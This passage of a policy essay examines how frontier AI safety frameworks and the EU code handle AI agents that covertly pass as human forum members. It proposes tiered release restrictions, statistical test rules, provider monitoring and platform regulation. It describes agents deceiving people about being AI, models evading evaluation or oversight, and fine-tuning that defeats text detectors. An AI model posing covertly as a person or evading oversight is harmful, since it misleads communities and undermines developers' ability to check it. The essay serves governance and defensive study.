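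Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model at this level, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. The second reason is weaker for agents that pass as human, because people who can learn to distrust a pushy chatbot can still hardly defend themselves against an account they mistake for, say, a fellow gardener.

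The definition would also miss some false consensus, which can work through the number of accounts even if no single post is persuasive.

#### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has thresholds covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The usage policy bans influence operations. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Psychological Manipulation and Deceptive Content* notes that a dedicated team monitors for violations and that Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access.

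Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation and describes a system of tiers. Anthropic therefore assesses manipulation where regulation requires it, but its voluntary policy has no threshold for it.

#### The EU code

The code's definition of harmful manipulation comes closest to covering covert blending. It emphasizes cases "where individuals are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". But a forum member may detect the influence, such as an account promoting rain barrels, without knowing that the account belongs to an AI.

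The code has more force than a company's own policy because developers who sign it agree not to proceed with a model unless they find its risks acceptable. If they find the risks unacceptable, they must restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, as necessary. A signatory could include AI agents covertly passing as human among its scenarios for harmful manipulation without any change to the code.

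Some thresholds that mention stealth or evading detection are for risks other than covert blending. OpenAI has one for models that reliably evade its evaluation methods, and Google has one for models that can get around basic oversight. Both concern a model that hides what it is doing from its developers, which has little to do with whether strangers on a forum take it for a person.

### An illustrative scheme

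The scheme below is an illustration. No developer or regulator has proposed it, and its numbers would need support from real tests. A model reaches a step when its agents meet all four conditions in the six-week test. The reference agent runs on the best open-weight model, and the testers prepare it as carefully as the agents being tested.

| Step | Excess suspicion | Time until members have accused half the agents | Human help per account | Cost per surviving account | Response |
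|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 25 points | At least 2 weeks | Under 5 hours | Under $100 | Logging and abuse monitoring |
| 2 | Under 10 points | At least 4 weeks | Under 30 minutes | Less than half the reference agent's | Limits on bulk account activity, and vetted access |
| 3 | Under 10 points | More than 6 weeks | None | Less than a quarter of the reference agent's | Delayed release |

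At step 1, the developer keeps records long enough to investigate complaints, looks for customers who run many personas, and gives platforms someone to contact. At step 2, it also limits how many outside accounts one customer's agents can open or operate. A customer with a good reason to exceed the limit, such as a research group, must identify itself and explain what it is doing. The EU code likewise suggests starting with vetted users and widening access gradually. At step 3, the developer delays the release until outside testers have tried and failed to get around these limits.

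Suppose members accuse a new model's agents 4 points more often than they accuse newcomers, and half of the agents are accused within five weeks. The agents need no help and cost $9 per surviving account, compared with $28 for the reference agent. The model meets every condition for step 2. It falls short of step 3 because half of its agents were accused within five weeks, and because $9 is about a third of $28 and step 3 requires less than a quarter.

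Now suppose that, six months later, someone releases an open-weight model whose agents cost $10. The first model's cost is now 90% of the reference agent's, so it drops back to step 1. Limiting it no longer achieves much, because operators can use the open-weight model instead. The drawback is that the limits end just as covert accounts become cheap for everyone, which leaves platforms to do most of the work of stopping those accounts. Step 1 therefore has a fixed price limit, so that logging and monitoring continue whatever other models are available.

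Requiring all four conditions creates loopholes too. A developer could stay below step 2 by having its staff help the agents more than necessary, so someone outside the company should prepare the agents. An agent that members nearly always catch would trigger none of the steps, even if it cost so little that an operator could afford thousands. In a stricter version, a very low cost per surviving account could trigger step 1 by itself.

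### Three out of 30, or 30 out of 300

If members catch 3 of 30 agents in six weeks, the detection rate is 10%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, so the members may be missing nearly every agent or catching more than a quarter of them. If they catch 30 of 300, the rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 7% to 14%.

Suppose a rule restricts any model if members would catch fewer than 20% of its agents in six weeks. With 300 agents, the whole interval is below 20%, so the rule would restrict the model, but with only 30, the true rate could be above or below the limit.

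A rule based only on the observed rate can also clear a model too easily. If members catch 8 of 30 agents, the observed rate of 27% is above the limit, but the interval runs from about 12% to 46%. If they catch 80 of 300, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 22% to 32%. Only the larger test gives good evidence that the true rate is above the limit.

Developers can also get a passing result by repeating a small test. Suppose the true detection rate is 15%, so the model should face restrictions. A test with 30 agents has a 29% chance of showing a rate of 20% or more, which would clear the model. A developer that ran three such tests and reported only the highest rate would clear it 64% of the time. With 300 agents, the chance in a single test is about 1%.

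A better rule is to restrict the model unless the whole interval is on the safe side of the limit. The developer then has a reason to run a larger test, because an inconclusive result counts against its model. OpenAI already does something similar for other risks, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests.

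The same rule works for excess suspicion. If the margin is 10 points, a developer that wants to avoid restrictions should have to show that the whole interval is above 10 points.

The drawback is that some harmless models will face restrictions. Unnecessary logging hardly matters, but a needless delay could be expensive. If the interval for a step 3 condition includes the limit, the developer could delay the release just long enough to run a larger test.

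These intervals assume that each agent gives independent evidence. If the 300 agents share 12 personas and show the modest correlation used earlier for such groups, they provide only as much evidence as about 136 independent agents. The interval for 30 out of 300 then widens to about 6% to 16%, still below the 20% limit.

### Monitoring after release

OpenAI's preference for monitoring over tests has some merit, because a test can't predict who will misuse a model, and much of the harm depends on things outside the model, such as how many accounts an operator owns and how many people see their posts. But monitoring can't help until misuse has started. The AI Office also said that analyzing how people use released models can complement earlier tests, not replace them.

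The company that provides a model can see its customers' instructions. If a customer asks for forty fictional gardeners with different childhoods and the same opinion of a fertiliser, the company can see that request before anything is posted under their names. It usually can't see whether the text went online, whether anyone read it or what happened to the account that posted it.

A platform, by contrast, can see login times, connections between accounts, members' reports and every post, including posts written by hand or with another company's model. It can't see the instructions given to an agent, so it may not be able to tell whether forty accounts that like the same fertiliser belong to one operator or to members of a gardening club that got a discount.

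Platforms and model providers could learn much more together. A platform could send a provider some suspicious posts, and the provider could check whether its model wrote them all for one customer. Providers already share some information. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes passing intelligence to authorities and industry partners where the company considers this appropriate. Nearly all the misuse in that report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a model from its more powerful Fable or Mythos classes. That could mean that operators don't need the most powerful models, or that restrictions and limited access kept operators from using them.

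A match between a post and a provider's records doesn't prove covert blending, because someone who wrote a post and had a model correct the grammar before publishing it would also match. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to look for other behavior, such as running many identities or posting text without reading it.

Monitoring at this scale reduces customers' privacy. Suppose a provider has 100 million customers and 1,000 of them run covert accounts. A filter that catches 90% of those operators and wrongly flags one in a thousand other customers would flag 900 operators and about 100,000 innocent customers. If employees checked every flag, they would read the conversations of about 111 innocent customers for each operator they found, including some conversations about illness, divorce or trouble at work.

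To reduce the intrusion, providers could use logging methods that protect privacy or analyze metadata, such as the time and number of requests, both of which the EU code mentions. They would need to read far fewer private conversations if they first filtered for single customers operating many outside accounts. They could also share only the posts in question and the names of the accounts that published them, which are already public, instead of a customer's whole history. Even so, a platform in a repressive country could ask for the same help in finding a dissident who uses a model to disguise their writing style. Providers should therefore require separate evidence of a coordinated operation before sharing anything about a customer.

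### Models that nobody can monitor

None of this works for an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers. The developer can't see the model's instructions, suspend the operator or take the model back. It also can't stop anyone from removing the safeguards or fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning cost Dawkins and colleagues at most $26 and reduced GPTZero's accuracy on the model's text to about chance.

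Tests before release matter most for models whose weights will be published, because the company can't monitor their use or restrict them afterward. These tests should cover what others could later build from the model, including fine-tuned versions and better tools for memory and scheduling. A company that only sells access to its model can start with loose restrictions and tighten them if covert accounts appear.

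Under the EU code, a developer can take a middle course by offering the model through its own service and withholding the weights at first. Several months of use might show whether operators want the model for covert accounts, although careful operators could wait for the weights. Google's framework gives the company more freedom, allowing weaker protection for a model's weights if Google judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

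Researchers can study an open-weight model freely and keep a copy for comparison in later years, which a good test of covert blending needs. The threshold for restricting a release should depend on how much the release adds to what people can already do. Withholding weights achieves little if equally good ones are already available. But if the model is the first that can run hundreds of accounts for weeks without help, publishing it gives that ability to everyone permanently.

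A developer that does publish can still help platforms. The code lists "offering tools for other actors" among its examples of safeguards. For covert blending, the developer could offer a classifier trained on text from several fine-tuned versions of its own model. It might be better to give the classifier only to platforms, because operators could test their agents against a public one.

### Regulating conduct and platforms instead

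Some of these difficulties suggest that restrictions should target operators rather than models. The harm comes from operators who deceive people, whether they use a new model, an old one or a room full of employees. A law against running networks of fake accounts would cover all three cases. Unlike a restriction on models that write like people, it would not affect language learners, novelists or others who simply want natural prose.

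Platforms are a promising place to act for the same reason. They can limit how fast new accounts post, look for coordinated groups and ask suspicious accounts for evidence that a person runs them, perhaps a personhood credential. They can do all of this without knowing which model an operator uses. Schroeder and colleagues trace the harm to design, commercial incentives and governance, and recommend using practical mechanisms at several points instead of relying on voluntary compliance. Jaidka and Ahmed, in their study of the Zurich comments, argue that disclosure rules alone aren't enough and that audits should examine how AI systems make themselves credible.

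One reply is that rules about conduct work only after the operator is caught, and covert blending is the ability to avoid being caught. Even then, the rules may not be enforceable against an operator abroad. Platforms may also be reluctant to help, because removing active accounts makes a site look less popular.

The number of companies a rule covers also matters. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. A regulator can inspect that many companies in a year, but not every forum, dating app and comment section. A large platform can employ a team to look for coordinated accounts. The gardening forum may have two volunteer moderators, who might close it if they had a duty to detect AI agents.

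For now, rules on conduct and platforms should probably be the main safeguard, because they still apply when an operator switches to an open-weight model. The case for restricting a model becomes strong when tests show that it can do something operators can't get elsewhere, such as running hundreds of accounts for six weeks without human help. Two volunteer moderators can't keep up with that, and the delay from a restriction would at least give the developers of their forum software some time to prepare.
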